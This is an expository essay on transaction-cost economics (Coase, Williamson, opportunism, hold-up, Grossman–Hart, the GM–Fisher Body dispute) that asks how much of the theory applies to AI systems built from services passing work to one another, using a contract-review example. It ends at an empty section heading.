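# Opportunism in transaction-cost economics, and what is left of the theory for AI services without self-interest

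## What is transaction-cost economics, and what is an AI service?

Transaction-cost economics explains which work a company does itself and which it buys from others. The economists Ronald Coase and Oliver Williamson founded it. Coase argued in 1937 that using a market costs more than the price of the goods, and that firms exist because they sometimes avoid this extra cost. From 1971, Williamson derived predictions from this idea and two assumptions about people, that nobody can foresee everything and that some people will lie or break their word when it benefits them. He called the second trait opportunism.

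AI developers now build systems from separate parts that pass work to one another, somewhat as firms do. One part reads a document, another looks things up, and another writes. Like firms, these parts cannot foresee everything. But it is much less obvious that the part that reads would ever cheat the part that writes, or what it would gain by doing so, and much of Williamson's argument depends on cheating.

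### Why firms exist

Economists of the 1930s described an economy that prices coordinate with nobody in charge. If labour or material earns more in one use than in another, it moves to the better-paid use until the gap closes. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, pointed out that this is a poor description of the inside of a firm, where a workman moves from one department to another because someone ordered him to, not because prices changed. He asked why firms employ managers if prices can do all the coordinating.

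The question had political implications. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) recalled that Lenin had promised to run the Russian economy as one big factory. Many Western economists called that impossible, yet the West had its own factories, some extremely large, which managers ran by plan. Coase found his answer by the summer of 1932 and gave it in a lecture in Dundee that October, when he was twenty-one.

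His answer was that using prices is costly. A buyer has to find out the prices, negotiate a contract for each exchange, inspect what arrives and settle any dispute. A firm replaces many of these contracts with one. An employee agrees, for a wage, to follow an employer's directions within certain limits, so the employer need not negotiate again each time the work changes. The saving is greatest in long dealings. The further ahead a buyer looks, the less she can say about what she will want the supplier to do, so the two sides agree in general terms and she fills in the detail later. Coase expected firms to appear where very short contracts work poorly, and more often for labour than for goods, because a buyer can state the main features of goods in advance.

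Coase also had to explain why one giant firm does not take over the whole economy. He thought that the costs of directing work rise with a firm's size, because each additional transaction is harder to organise and the person in charge makes more mistakes about where to put people and materials. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as carrying it out on the open market or having another firm organise it. These costs would exist even if everyone were honest, because people would still have to find out prices, agree terms and give directions.

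### From the firm to the single decision

Coase had named a kind of cost without saying when it would be large, so critics could object that anyone can explain any business arrangement after the fact by pointing to some transaction cost. Williamson (1971), in *The Vertical Integration of Production*, narrowed the problem to a manager's choice between making a component the company needs and buying it. Making the component is an example of vertical integration, which means bringing a stage of production under the same control as the stage that uses it.

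Williamson came to transaction-cost economics through competition law. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) described advising the antitrust division of the US Department of Justice in 1966 and 1967. The government was attacking the restrictions that the bicycle maker Schwinn placed on its franchised dealers, and economists of the time tended to see any unfamiliar arrangement as an attempt to gain monopoly power. Williamson suspected that the restrictions might simply hold the franchise system together. When he went back to teaching, he and his students worked through the literature on vertical integration and found that questions of organisation played no significant part in it.

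Williamson's unit of analysis is the transaction. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), he wrote that a transaction occurs when a good or service passes "across a technologically separable interface", where one stage of work ends and another begins. He compared this interface to the point where two gears meet, and transaction cost to friction. In his account, some of this cost arises before the parties sign, when they draft, negotiate and build in protections, and some arises afterwards, when the deal no longer fits the circumstances and they haggle over how to fix it.

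A transaction in this sense can take place within a single company, without a sale. An engine block that goes from a company's foundry to its own assembly line crosses an interface, and the company has chosen to organise that transfer by hierarchy, meaning direction inside a firm instead of exchange between independent parties. Under hierarchy, a common boss can order changes and settle disputes without going to court. However, incentives are weaker, because a department on a fixed budget doesn't keep what it saves, as an independent supplier would.

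### Contracts with gaps

Williamson took his view of the human mind from Herbert Simon, one of his teachers at Carnegie, who described people as "intendedly rational, but only limitedly so". Under this idea, called bounded rationality, people try to act sensibly but can only foresee, work out and put into words so much. In *Transaction cost economics*, an overview for students, Williamson drew the most important consequence for organisation, which is that every complex contract is incomplete.

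*Transaction-Cost Economics* (Williamson 1979) distinguishes several ways that gaps in contracts arise. Suppose a school hires a bus company for five years. They can agree on the routes and a formula for the price of fuel, but they cannot plan for a bridge closing in the third year if neither of them expects it. Even if they did expect it, they could not say today which detour would be best. And if the contract allows a refund for "serious delay", they may honestly disagree about whether forty minutes counts.

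### What makes one transaction harder than another

To predict which transactions firms will bring inside, Williamson described each one by three attributes.

Asset specificity is the degree to which an investment loses its value outside one particular relationship. A shop that loses the sale of a refrigerator can sell it to the next customer, but a carpenter who has cut cupboards to fit one crooked kitchen has no other buyer. The householder, with half a kitchen on the wall, cannot easily bring in another carpenter, so both are tied to the deal. The investment can also be in skill or in a shared way of talking. Williamson borrowed the case of a German machine for blowing lamp bulbs. An exact copy in Hungary failed for a whole year to produce one flawless bulb, which he took to show how much of the machine's value lay in what its operators had learned. People who deal with each other for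 a long time also develop a private shorthand, which saves explanation but is of no use with anyone else.

Uncertainty is the degree to which circumstances may upset the plan. An order of printer paper for next Tuesday involves little uncertainty, but a repair to an old roof involves much more, because nobody can see the state of the timbers until the tiles come off.

Frequency is how often the same kind of transaction recurs. A café that takes bread every morning has reason to set up a special arrangement with its baker, because it can spread the cost over hundreds of deliveries, while a family that moves house once in ten years has no reason to set one up with a removal firm.

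Holding uncertainty at a middling level, Williamson crossed the other two attributes and gave an example for each combination:

| | Nothing specific to the buyer | Partly specific | Wholly specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Occasional** | Standard equipment | Customised equipment | Building a plant |
| **Recurrent** | Standard material | Customised material | Half-finished goods passing between neighbouring plants |

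The theory predicts that companies will buy the items on the left from the market and tend to make those at the bottom right themselves. This prediction depends mostly on specificity. By 2009 Williamson listed complexity in place of frequency, and he singled out specific assets and large, unplanned disturbances as the attributes that had mattered most. He saw specificity as dangerous because it invites opportunism, "self-interest seeking with guile." A partner who knows that the other side cannot leave may use the next gap in the contract to extract better terms.

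### AI services and systems made of them

An AI service is an AI system that performs a bounded task on request and that users can combine with other services. A machine translation service, for example, takes text in one language, returns it in another, and then stops. The definition depends on what the system does, not how it works inside, so a general language model counts as a translation service when a developer sets it up only to translate.

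Services become more useful in combination. For example, a company that wants help reviewing long supply contracts could build a system from four services. A document reader lists the clauses in a contract. A legal researcher finds the statutes and court decisions that bear on each clause. A drafter rewrites the clauses that cause trouble, and a checker compares the new wording with the original contract and the researcher's results. A fifth service, the orchestrator, receives the company's request, calls the others in a suitable order and passes the results along. Each passing of work or instructions is a hand-off. It is also a transaction in Williamson's sense, even though no money changes hands, because one stage ends there and another begins.

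Bounded rationality has a counterpart in such a system. Suppose the orchestrator asks the researcher whether a clause capping the supplier's liability is enforceable. An appendix places the whole contract under Swiss law, but the orchestrator does not mention this because nothing in the clause pointed to the appendix. The researcher returns an accurate answer about English law. The instruction was an incomplete contract, and the review went wrong even though no part of the system misled another.

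The company could instead bundle all four capabilities into one agent, which would read, research, draft and check in a single run with access to the whole file. Like vertical integration, bundling removes hand-offs between separately run stages, but the two are different decisions. A company may own all four services and still run them apart, or rent one bundled agent from an outside supplier.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a world of such services on a much larger scale. Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services", a widening range of bounded services, some coordinating others and some developing new ones, until together they can do whatever a general intelligence could do. This was an alternative to the common picture of a very capable system as one rational agent pursuing a goal. He expected specialised parts to have lasting advantages. In 2023, with large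 language models in wide use, he reviewed the report section by section and found that the overall picture still fitted. But he had imagined specialised systems behind specialised services, and now one general model could supply many services. He granted that this weakened, without destroying, his argument that a single general agent would be the more complicated thing to build, and that such agents looked easier to reach than he had supposed. In the contract-review system, the reader, researcher, drafter and checker may all be the same model under different instructions, so its builders are free to divide the work or bundle it.

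Dividing work has costs even when every part does its best. Specification cost is the cost of stating what one wants well enough for another party to do it, such as telling the researcher which country's law applies. Verification cost is the cost of finding out whether the delivered work is what one wanted, which is most of the checker's job in the example. Communication cost is the cost of moving the needed information between parties, including whatever gets lost on the way, like the appendix that the researcher never saw. Baldwin (2007), in *Where do transactions come from*, made a similar distinction in the economics of firms, separating the "mundane" costs of defining, measuring and paying for whatever changes hands from the opportunistic costs that Williamson focused on. She also objected that he took the interfaces between stages as given, although designers can move them by reorganising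 the work. The builders of an AI system do this whenever they decide where one service stops and the next begins.

Williamson's own remarks do not settle how much these mundane costs matter. He wrote in 1985 that the main problems of economic organisation "would vanish or be vastly transformed" unless bounded rationality and opportunism were both present. In his view, robots meet the standard of perfect obedience at no cost in social conditioning, though only over a limited range of tasks. If the problems vanish, the company may choose between four services and one agent on technical merit alone. If they only change, specification, verification and communication still bear on the choice. Williamson based his theory on the fear that a partner will cheat, but some of its predictions may then hold for other reasons, even when the parts of a system have no interests of their own.

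## How does opportunism lead firms to make rather than buy?

Williamson defined opportunism as self-interest seeking with guile. It includes lying, stealing and breaking promises, but he mostly had in mind subtler behaviour, in which someone withholds or distorts information to gain an advantage. By this definition, a builder who charges for bricks he never laid is opportunistic, and so is one who finds damp behind a wall and keeps quiet about it until the customer has signed. Opportunism can occur before or after a deal is made. For example, some insurance applicants hide an illness to get a cheaper policy, and some policyholders stop locking their doors once they are insured against theft.

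Williamson assumed that some people are opportunistic some of the time, and that it is hard to tell in advance who they are. In *Opportunism and its Critics*, Williamson (1993) added that most people do business most of the time with little or no thought of opportunism. But a buyer who cannot identify the opportunistic suppliers has to take precautions against every supplier, including the honest ones, so a small minority can affect how everyone trades.

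### Three grades of self-interest

Opportunism is the strongest of three grades of self-interest that Williamson distinguished. Below it is simple self-interest, in which a person bargains as hard as her position allows but answers questions truthfully and keeps her word. In the textbook chapter *Transaction cost economics and the firm*, David Kreps imagines a treasure buried in a field whose owner does not know where to dig. If the owner asks a man who knows the spot and he declines to answer, he counts as opportunistic, although he has told no lie. Kreps grants that this stretches the word a long way.

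The weakest grade is obedience, in which a person has no interest of his own to pursue. Williamson took his description of it from the economist Adolph Lowe, who imagined an economy run entirely by a central plan, with officials who carry out the plan because they fully share its goals. Economic life there would be almost wholly a matter of technique. Williamson thought it unrealistic to expect this of people. He argued that communities that rely on goodwill are fragile because people without goodwill can join and exploit the rest, so a cooperative must screen its members and punish abuses to last. But he allowed that problems of organisation would be much simpler if people came as close to obedience as robots do. Obedience concerns only motive, so an obedient worker will not exploit a vague instruction but may still do the wrong thing.

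### How a hold-up comes about

Opportunism leads a firm to make a component in-house through several steps, which an invented example can illustrate. A software company offers to tune a document-reading service to the contracts of one shipping company. Amounts are in thousands of dollars. The tuning costs 100, which the supplier must pay before anything else happens. Running the service afterwards costs 20. The result is worth 180 to the shipping company, while the best other customer would pay 50 for it. The two companies agree on a price of 130, so the supplier gains 10 and the shipping company gains 50, for a joint gain of 60.

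Their contract is incomplete because neither side can foresee every kind of document the service will have to read. In the second year, the shipping company adopts a new standard form, and the contract does not settle whether adapting the service to it is part of the job. By then the supplier has made its specific investment, spending 100 on something that only one customer values at more than 50.

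Before the two companies signed, several suppliers could have bid for the work, and each could have worked for somebody else. Once the tuning is done, the shipping company cannot get an equivalent service from the losing bidders without paying for the tuning again, and the supplier cannot get a similar price elsewhere. Williamson called this change from many bidders to two parties that depend on each other the fundamental transformation. He said economists had overlooked it for so long because they liked to imagine contracts that settle everything at the outset, were reluctant to assume opportunism, and had only recently begun to spell out the idea of asset specificity.

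The shipping company can now exploit the gap by claiming that the service no longer meets the contract and refusing to pay more than 50. The supplier could sue, but a court would have to work out what the two sides meant by a "tuned" service, and the case could take years. The supplier could also walk away, but nobody else would pay more than 50 either. If it accepts, it covers the running cost of 20 and recovers only 30 of the 100 it spent on tuning, so it loses 70 instead of gaining 10.

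This is a hold-up. *The holdup game* (2020), a survey of the idea, credits the economist Victor Goldberg with bringing the term into modern use in 1976, to describe a firm that builds its plant at a site and then can no longer choose freely among suppliers. The hold-up itself only moves money between the two sides, since the shipping company gains the 80 that the supplier loses. But a supplier who expects a hold-up does not tune the service in the first place, and the joint gain of 60 is lost.

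The supplier can also act opportunistically, by raising the price if the shipping company has dismissed the clerks who used to read its contracts. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, described the same danger on both sides of a deal between a publisher and the owner of a printing press. The publisher might claim that the newspaper trade is depressed to get a lower rent, and the press owner might invent breakdowns to get a higher one. In their example, the publisher pays $5,500 a day for the press and the next-best customer would pay $3,500, so the two sides can dispute $2,000 a day once the press is in place. The corresponding figure for the document reader is 80, the difference between 130 and 50.

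Klein and colleagues used this measure to explain why newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers generally do not. A newspaper that misses a night's printing loses that day's sales, so whoever controls the nearest press has power over it. A book publisher plans much further ahead and can use a printer anywhere in the country, so no single press owner can do it much harm. Klein and colleagues also pointed out that fear of a hold-up costs money even when none occurs, because companies pay for standby equipment and larger stocks to strengthen their position in case of a dispute.

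### Safeguards and their price

There are usually cheaper safeguards against a hold-up than buying the other company. A contract can set a penalty for ending the deal early. The parties can name an arbitrator who knows the trade and can settle disputes faster than a court. They can also trade in both directions, so that each has something to lose. Williamson argued that the price, the hazard and the safeguard have to be worked out together. He compared three cases, all with suppliers who need to break even on average. A general-purpose product involves no hazard, so an ordinary market price is enough. A product made for one buyer, without a safeguard, costs more because the supplier charges for the risk. Adding a safeguard lowers that product's price.

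In the document reader example, a supplier with complete protection breaks even at 120, the cost of tuning plus the cost of running. If it expects the shipping company to force the price down to 50 one time in eight, it needs 130, because seven payments of 130 and one of 50 average 120. If it expects this half the time, it needs 190, which is more than the service is worth to the shipping company, so they cannot agree on any price. A buyer therefore cannot expect both a low price and complete freedom to change the terms later.

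Williamson applied the same reasoning to company towns, which most people remember as places where employers abused their workers. He imagined a mine forty miles from the nearest city, in a climate where workers need solid houses. A miner who builds his own house there will lose most of its value if he loses his job, so he will want higher wages to cover the risk or a promise that the company will buy the house back. Williamson concluded that the mining company should own the houses and rent them out on long leases that bind the company but let tenants leave easily. The company then bears the risk of the specific investment, and workers have less to fear from the company.

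However, a safeguard for one side can expose the other. Suppose the shipping company pays 80 in advance and 50 on delivery. It can no longer gain by threatening to pay only 50 at the end, because that is all it still owes. But it has paid 80 before seeing any work, and the supplier may do a careless job or ask for more. The parties can add another clause to deal with that, and another to deal with the problems the new clause creates. The more uncertain the future, the more of these gaps the contract will have. Uncertainty matters much less for general-purpose products, since a dissatisfied customer can go elsewhere.

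Integration removes the quarrel over price, because the same owner receives one department's gains and bears the other's losses. It also makes uncooperative people easier to deal with, because an employee who falls out with the shipping company leaves the tuned service behind, whereas an independent supplier would keep it. Williamson added that internal auditors find out more than outside ones, since employees of one company share an interest in its survival and are more willing to tell an internal auditor where to look.

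This does not prove that integration is cheaper than contracting. Klein and colleagues assumed that as investments become more specific, the cost of protecting them by contract rises faster than the cost of owning both sides of the transaction, and they called this the crucial assumption of their analysis. The prediction that firms will make what is specific to them depends on this assumption. It is plausible, because a larger potential gain gives people more reason to look for a way around a contract.

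### What happens when one ingredient is missing

In Williamson's theory, a hold-up needs bounded rationality, opportunism and asset specificity together. In his 1985 book, he set out what happens to contracts when one of these is missing and the future is uncertain:

| Missing ingredient | What the parties can rely on | Why it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded rationality | Planning | They foresee every event and settle it in the original contract |
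| Opportunism | Promise | They leave gaps, but each can trust the other to fill them fairly |
| Asset specificity | Competition | Either side can leave and find an equally good partner |
| None | Governance | Nothing above is enough, so they need safeguards or a common owner |

In the planning case, even thoroughly dishonest parties can write a contract that covers the shipping company's new form, because they know in advance that it is coming. In the competition case, the tuned service would be worth as much to other customers as to the shipping company, so if the company threatened to pay only 50, the supplier would sell to one of them. Williamson also had to assume in the competition case that courts would punish outright fraud, and he admitted that he had no real justification for this.

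Williamson concluded that most hierarchy would vanish without opportunism because the parties could rely on a promise he called a general clause. Each side promises to disclose all relevant information, to do whatever maximizes joint profit, and to divide any gains in an agreed ratio. Anyone can make this promise, but it can replace a detailed contract only among people who will keep it even when doing so is against their interest.

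### Hold-up between honest partners

In the example, the shipping company used a pretext to force the price down, but the supplier can lose money even if nobody lies. Suppose the shipping company really does need the service to read a new form, and both sides acknowledge that the old price does not cover the new work. They show each other their figures and agree to split equally whatever they gain by dealing with each other rather than parting.

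The supplier has already spent the 100 on tuning, so that spending no longer affects what either side gains from a new agreement. If they reach one, the service produces output worth 180 at a running cost of 20, a gain of 160. If the talks fail, the supplier sells elsewhere for 50 and keeps 30 after running costs, and the shipping company gets nothing. An agreement is therefore worth 130 more than a breakdown, and each side takes 65 of that. The supplier ends up with 30 plus 65, or 95, which is 5 less than it spent on tuning. A supplier that foresees this refuses to tune the service.

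| | Price | Supplier's gain | Shipping company's gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deal runs as agreed | 130 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| The shipping company forces the price down | 50 | −70 | 130 | 60 |
| Both honestly renegotiate | 115 | −5 | 65 | 60 |
| The supplier refuses to invest | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, turned this into a general theory. In their model, two managers sign a contract and then each make an investment specific to the relationship. Later they decide how to use the firms' assets, and these decisions are too complicated to write into the first contract. Both managers know everything that matters, including what the other has invested. Renegotiating costs nothing, and they split the gains equally. As a result, they always make the best possible decisions once the time comes, and all the waste is in their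 earlier investments.

The reason is visible in the mathematics. Let B(a, q) be a manager's benefit, after subtracting her investment costs, when she invests an amount a and the parties later make the decisions q. Let q* be the decisions that are best for both managers together, and let q° be the decisions that the owners would make separately if talks failed. The investment that is best for both managers satisfies

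∂B(a, q\*)/∂a = 0,

which means that a little more investment would add nothing to the benefit under the best decisions. But because the managers split the gains from renegotiation equally, each one chooses her investment so that

½ ∂B(a, q°)/∂a + ½ ∂B(a, q\*)/∂a = 0.

The supplier's payoff gives half the weight to what the service would earn elsewhere if the deal broke down, even though it never does. The same is true of the document reader. Its supplier gets 95, which is half of the 160 that the service earns with the shipping company plus half of the 30 that it would earn elsewhere.

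For this reason, some economists think the word "opportunism" is no longer necessary. Peter Klein's *Does Transaction Cost Economics Need Opportunism?* (2006) argued that modern models of hold-up need only ordinary self-interest. In his view, Williamson needed a separate word in 1975 because economists then usually assumed that people kept to the rules, but they now treat lying and reneging as things self-interested people sometimes do. He mistakenly gave the 1978 article by Benjamin Klein and his coauthors as one example of a theory without opportunism, though it discusses "opportunistic behavior" at length. Grossman and Hart's model is a much better example, because its managers hide nothing from each other.

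Joe Mahoney, a management scholar, objected in a comment on Klein's post that people who break the rules make far more safeguards necessary than people who merely look after themselves. Klein replied that both have the same motive, but rule-breakers have more options. The numbers support both views. An honest renegotiation and a dishonest threat each stop the supplier from investing, so the problem does not depend on guile. But protecting the supplier from the threat would take a non-refundable advance of 70, compared with 5 for the honest renegotiation.

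The case of honest renegotiation also does not quite refute Williamson's claim about promises, because Grossman and Hart's managers tell the truth but have not promised in advance how to share the gains. Williamson's honest traders make such a promise and keep it. If the shipping company had agreed that the supplier would always recover its 100 before they divided anything else, and had kept to that, the supplier would have gone ahead with the tuning. To prevent a hold-up, the two sides have to be honest about the facts and also commit to a way of sharing the gains before one of them invests.

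### Why one company does not do everything

If common ownership prevents hold-ups, Coase's question of why one giant firm does not take over the economy becomes harder to answer. Williamson argued that a company could buy its supplier, tell it to carry on as before, and step in only when this would bring a gain. He called this selective intervention. The merged company could do everything the two had done separately, and sometimes do it better. The same would be true of the next merger, and eventually one company would own everything.

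Many explanations of why this does not happen fail, including one that Williamson gave in the 1960s. He argued that information degrades as it passes through the layers of a large organisation. The psychologist F. C. Bartlett had shown how badly information can degrade when he had eighteen people copy a drawing of an owl, each working from the previous person's copy, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. But a head office that leaves its divisions alone does not need to pass everything up and down the hierarchy, so the problem need not arise.

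Williamson's new answer was that a promise of selective intervention breaks down in practice. Suppose the shipping company buys the software supplier, keeps its founder as manager, and promises that she can keep all her unit's profits, as she did when she owned it. But she no longer owns the service, so she can raise this year's profit by neglecting maintenance and leave the consequences to her successor. The hold-up problem also returns inside the company's accounts, because the shipping company now sets the prices its departments pay each other. It can cut the internal price from 130 to 50, or charge her unit a larger share of head-office costs, and she cannot take the service and leave.

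If both of them foresee this, she will insist on being paid in full when she sells, and the company will put her on a salary. That removes most of her reason to neglect maintenance, but also much of her reason to keep costs down. A similar problem affects new ideas. When a department makes a successful improvement, other departments say they helped and ask for a share of the reward. An independent supplier can refuse such a request, but managers inside a company are under pressure to be fair to everyone, so inventors come to expect only part of the benefit of their work.

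Grossman and Hart reached a similar conclusion by defining ownership as the right to decide everything about an asset that a contract has not assigned to someone else. Because nobody could list these decisions beforehand, an owner cannot sign a binding agreement to interfere only in certain cases. They also thought earlier theories had not explained what changes when a self-interested owner becomes an equally self-interested employee. In their model, a company can inspect a separate supplier just as well as its own subsidiary, so better auditing cannot be a benefit of integration. Williamson disagreed, arguing that people inside a company cooperate more with its auditors.

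In Grossman and Hart's account, ownership strengthens one manager's incentives at the expense of the other's. Their example is a power station next to a coal mine. If the coal turns out to contain too much ash, a station that owns the mine can order the miners to dig elsewhere, and a mine that owns the station can order a change to the boiler. In either case, the manager without control has less reason to invest. Grossman and Hart concluded that one firm should own both businesses when the other manager's benefit hardly depends on the decisions in question, and that the firms should stay separate when each manager's benefit depends mainly on decisions about her own firm's assets.

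Williamson added several costs of bureaucracy that have little to do with the original owner. Managers tend to overestimate how much complexity they can handle, and some use the company's resources for their own purposes. Companies are also more forgiving than markets. A customer can drop a supplier of ordinary paper after one bad delivery, but an internal department that performs badly can expect an inquiry and a second chance, and some people take advantage of that. Managers also do each other favours. They can keep a failing plant open for years by replacing its machines one at a time, when each replacement looks sensible on its own and nobody asks whether the plant has a future. Williamson admitted that economists had studied these failures much less than the failures of markets, and he called his own examples merely suggestive.

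### General Motors and Fisher Body

Economists' standard example of hold-up, described by Klein and colleagues in 1978, is a deal between General Motors and the car-body maker Fisher Body. Around 1919, manufacturers were moving from open, largely wooden bodies to closed metal ones, which required expensive stamping equipment designed for a particular car. General Motors signed a ten-year contract to buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher. This protected Fisher's investment, because General Motors could no longer threaten to buy elsewhere. This commitment could also have let Fisher charge too much, so the contract limited the price to Fisher's costs plus 17.6 per cent, and to no more than Fisher charged other customers for similar bodies. An arbitrator would settle disputes.

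Then demand for closed cars grew much faster than either company had expected, and by 1924 they made up more than 65 per cent of General Motors' output. According to the 1978 account, General Motors thought the price had become unreasonable, because Fisher was now producing far more bodies with each dollar of capital. The contract's markup applied to wages but not to interest on capital, so Fisher could earn more by hiring extra workers than by investing in machinery. In the same account, Fisher also refused to build its plants next to General Motors' assembly plants, where they would have been most efficient but of little use to anyone else. General Motors found the arrangement intolerable and completed the purchase of Fisher in 1926. Much of this account comes from testimony that Alfred Sloan, who had run General Motors, gave in an antitrust case in 1952 and 1953, almost thirty years later.

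In 2000, several economists challenged the story. *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body*, a 2006 post on the blog Organizations and Markets, counted five independently written papers that questioned its basic facts. In *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, Coase noted that General Motors had owned 60 per cent of Fisher since 1919 and bought the remaining 40 per cent in 1926. He denied that Fisher had put its plants in the wrong places, thought it most implausible that the Fisher brothers had deliberately used inefficient methods, and found no evidence of a hold-up. Ramon Casadesus-Masanell and Daniel Spulber argued that the two companies had trusted each other and that Fisher's production technology was not specific to General Motors. In their view, General Motors wanted better coordination of production and stocks, a secure supply of bodies, and the brothers' skills as executives.

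The 1978 paper argued that the Fisher brothers had kept control of the company despite General Motors' 60 per cent stake, so the stake alone does not settle the matter. The location of the plants was a more serious problem for the paper. Benjamin Klein's reply to the critics, *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm* (2000), gave a narrower version of the story. In this version, the contract worked well for more than five years, until a surge in demand made it profitable for Fisher to exploit the cost-plus price. Fisher then failed to build a plant that General Motors needed near its factories in Flint, Michigan, and General Motors solved the problem by buying the company and paying Fisher something extra.

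The argument became sharper when Klein obtained a copy of the original 1919 contract. According to Truth on the Market's *Klein v. Coase III* (2007), he sent it to Coase with a draft of his new paper, and Coase responded with an article that essentially accused him of fitting the facts to the theory. In a reply quoted in Organizations and Markets' *Ben Klein's Reply to Coase* (2007), Klein accepted that the contract had restricted inefficient methods and that Fisher had not misplaced its plants, but still maintained that Fisher had held up General Motors in 1922.

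Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, explained how Fisher could have held up General Motors even though all the plants it built between 1922 and 1924 were next to General Motors' own. On this account, Fisher first threatened the company by showing reluctance to build there, and the hold-up took place in the negotiations that followed. This is possible, and a successful threat would leave no misplaced plants. But this account makes the claim harder to test, and the claimed date of the hold-up had also moved, from more than five years into the contract to about three. *The holdup game* makes the general point that economists can define hold-up precisely but have trouble identifying real cases of it.

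The outcome may not have required guile. Roider (2006), in *Fisher Body revisited*, extended Grossman and Hart's theory to allow for contracts on quantities, and found that the extended theory could account for the supply contract, the investments and the change of ownership. His model also supported Klein's view that the surge in demand was decisive.

Freeland, in *Creating Holdup Through Vertical Integration*, used historical records to argue that the Fisher brothers did not hold up General Motors until after the merger, when they did so successfully as its employees. General Motors had bought into Fisher mainly to gain the brothers' expertise. By 1926 it was worried that they would leave, and it also had trouble financing new body plants.

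## Would firms disappear if nobody were opportunistic?

Freeland's version of the Fisher Body case is consistent with Williamson's view that ownership often limits opportunism at lower cost than a contract does, without eliminating it. Williamson also made a bolder claim, which he repeated in 1993, that without opportunism "most forms of complex contracting and hierarchy vanish". Some of his critics, such as the sociologist Mark Granovetter, thought he underrated trust between people. The claim could be true even if they are right, because it concerns what would happen if everyone were honest.

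### The argument for disappearance

Williamson's argument has five steps:

1. Nobody can foresee everything, so contracts have gaps.
2. The parties cover the gaps with the general clause, promising candour, cooperation and a fixed division of the gains.
3. The parties keep this promise without a court or a penalty to make them.
4. When something unforeseen happens, they therefore move quickly to the arrangement that is best for both of them together.
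5. A common owner could do no better, so nobody has a reason to replace the contract with a hierarchy.

In the tuned document reader example, the deal as originally agreed earned 60, of which the supplier got 10 and the shipping company 50. Suppose their general clause fixes these shares at one-sixth and five-sixths of whatever the deal earns after all costs. Adapting the service to the shipping company's new form then costs 12 and adds 24 to the service's value. The deal now earns 72, so the supplier gets 12 and the shipping company gets 60. Both gain from the adaptation, and a single owner of both companies would have made the same choice.

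The ratio gives two companies with different interests a reason to want the same thing, but it does not remove the temptation to lie. A supplier that reported a cost of 18 instead of 12 would get 11 as its share of the reported gain and keep the extra 6, ending up with 17 instead of 12. Williamson therefore treated keeping the promise as the hard part, and quoted Thomas Hobbes's remark that words are too weak to hold people to their agreements.

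Williamson later put the claim more strongly. The economist Geoffrey Hodgson (2004), in *Opportunism is not the only reason why firms exist*, quotes a 1999 passage in which Williamson wrote that the differences between private firms, public bureaus, nonprofits and markets "all vanish if opportunism is zeroed out". Members of every group would then pursue the same objective with the same commitment. Groups would adopt one another's useful practices, and nobody would haggle.

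This 1999 version adds the premise that all the traders share one objective. In 1985, Williamson's honest traders still had different interests. Truthful people can want different things, and the general clause has to cover much more when they do.

Honest parties who keep the promise may also fail to find the best arrangement, because they may not notice a problem or may choose the wrong remedy. In a footnote to his 1985 book, Williamson compared an economy of all-knowing cheats and one of honest people with ordinary minds. He expected the honest people to do worse, because they would overlook some opportunities and discover some mistakes too late. But he argued that vertical integration would not correct these failures, and he called this the critical point.

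His reason was that people who trust each other can delegate by contract. If the supplier understands documents better than the shipping company does, the two can agree that the supplier will decide how to read them, and reverse the arrangement when the shipping company has learned more. Because honest people keep their promises, two separate companies can arrange for themselves anything useful that a common boss could do. This is the reverse of selective intervention, in which a merged company tries to copy separate ones.

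The argument therefore depends less on the promise than on the last step, which compares a contract with a common owner. Honest companies will not exploit a gap in their contract, but they may still misunderstand each other more often than two departments of one company would.

### Five stages from intention to action

Hodgson accepted, for the sake of argument, everything Williamson had written about how common opportunism is. He disputed only that it is the sole reason for hierarchy, and he made his case by following one instruction from the person who gives it, the principal, to the person who carries it out, the agent. He distinguished five stages:

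X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → X₄ → X₅

X₁ is what the principal intends, and X₂ is what the principal says or writes. X₃ is what the agent takes the words to mean, X₄ is what the agent decides to do, and X₅ is what the agent does. The instruction can change at each of the four steps between them. Principals leave things out because they are short of time or do not know enough about the work. Agents interpret words through their own concepts, which never match the principal's exactly. Agents may also deliberately depart from what they think the principal wants, or act on a sound decision and get an unexpected result.

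Opportunism can enter only between X₃ and X₄, where the agent decides. It is one of several reasons an agent may depart from an instruction. The agent may also find the instruction racist or harmful to the environment, or believe that it contradicts the company's published strategy.

Hodgson's example came from a relative, a British personal assistant working in America. She brought her boss a one-page document, and the boss told her to "post it". In Britain that means to mail it, so she thought she should send it to the person named on it. The boss wanted it on the company notice board. The instruction was too short, and the two of them used "post" differently, but neither was trying to gain anything.

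A longer instruction would have reduced the risk of misunderstanding, but it would have taken more time to give. Hodgson argued that no instruction is long enough to remove the risk, because the meaning of every word depends on other words. Even a contract that provided for every possible event could therefore be misread, and somebody would still have to check the work. The difficulty is greater when the principal doesn't understand the work well enough to describe it, because the agent then has to infer what to do.

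The same chain applies to the contract-review system. Suppose a supplier's liability is capped at $50,000, the company wants to raise the cap to $500,000, and the orchestrator has received this request intact.

| Stage | What happens | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Intention (X₁) | The cap should rise to $500,000 | Nothing yet |
| Words (X₂) | The orchestrator sends the drafter the clause with the instruction "strengthen the liability cap" | The new figure is missing |
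| Interpretation (X₃) | The drafter treats this as a request to make the cap harder to challenge in court | The change now favours the supplier |
| Decision (X₄) | A cap on every claim would be strongest, but the drafter's builders have forbidden it to limit liability for deliberate damage, so it leaves that out | The drafter departs from the instruction as it understood it, for no gain of its own |
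| Action (X₅) | The drafter caps liability for "Losses", a term that the contract defines elsewhere to exclude late delivery | Claims for late delivery no longer have any cap |

The company asked for a higher cap, but the new clause makes the cap firmer at the old figure and accidentally leaves a gap in it. A checker that compares the new clause only with the original contract may find the gap, but it needs the company's request to discover that the figure should have changed.

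### Does misunderstanding call for a common owner?

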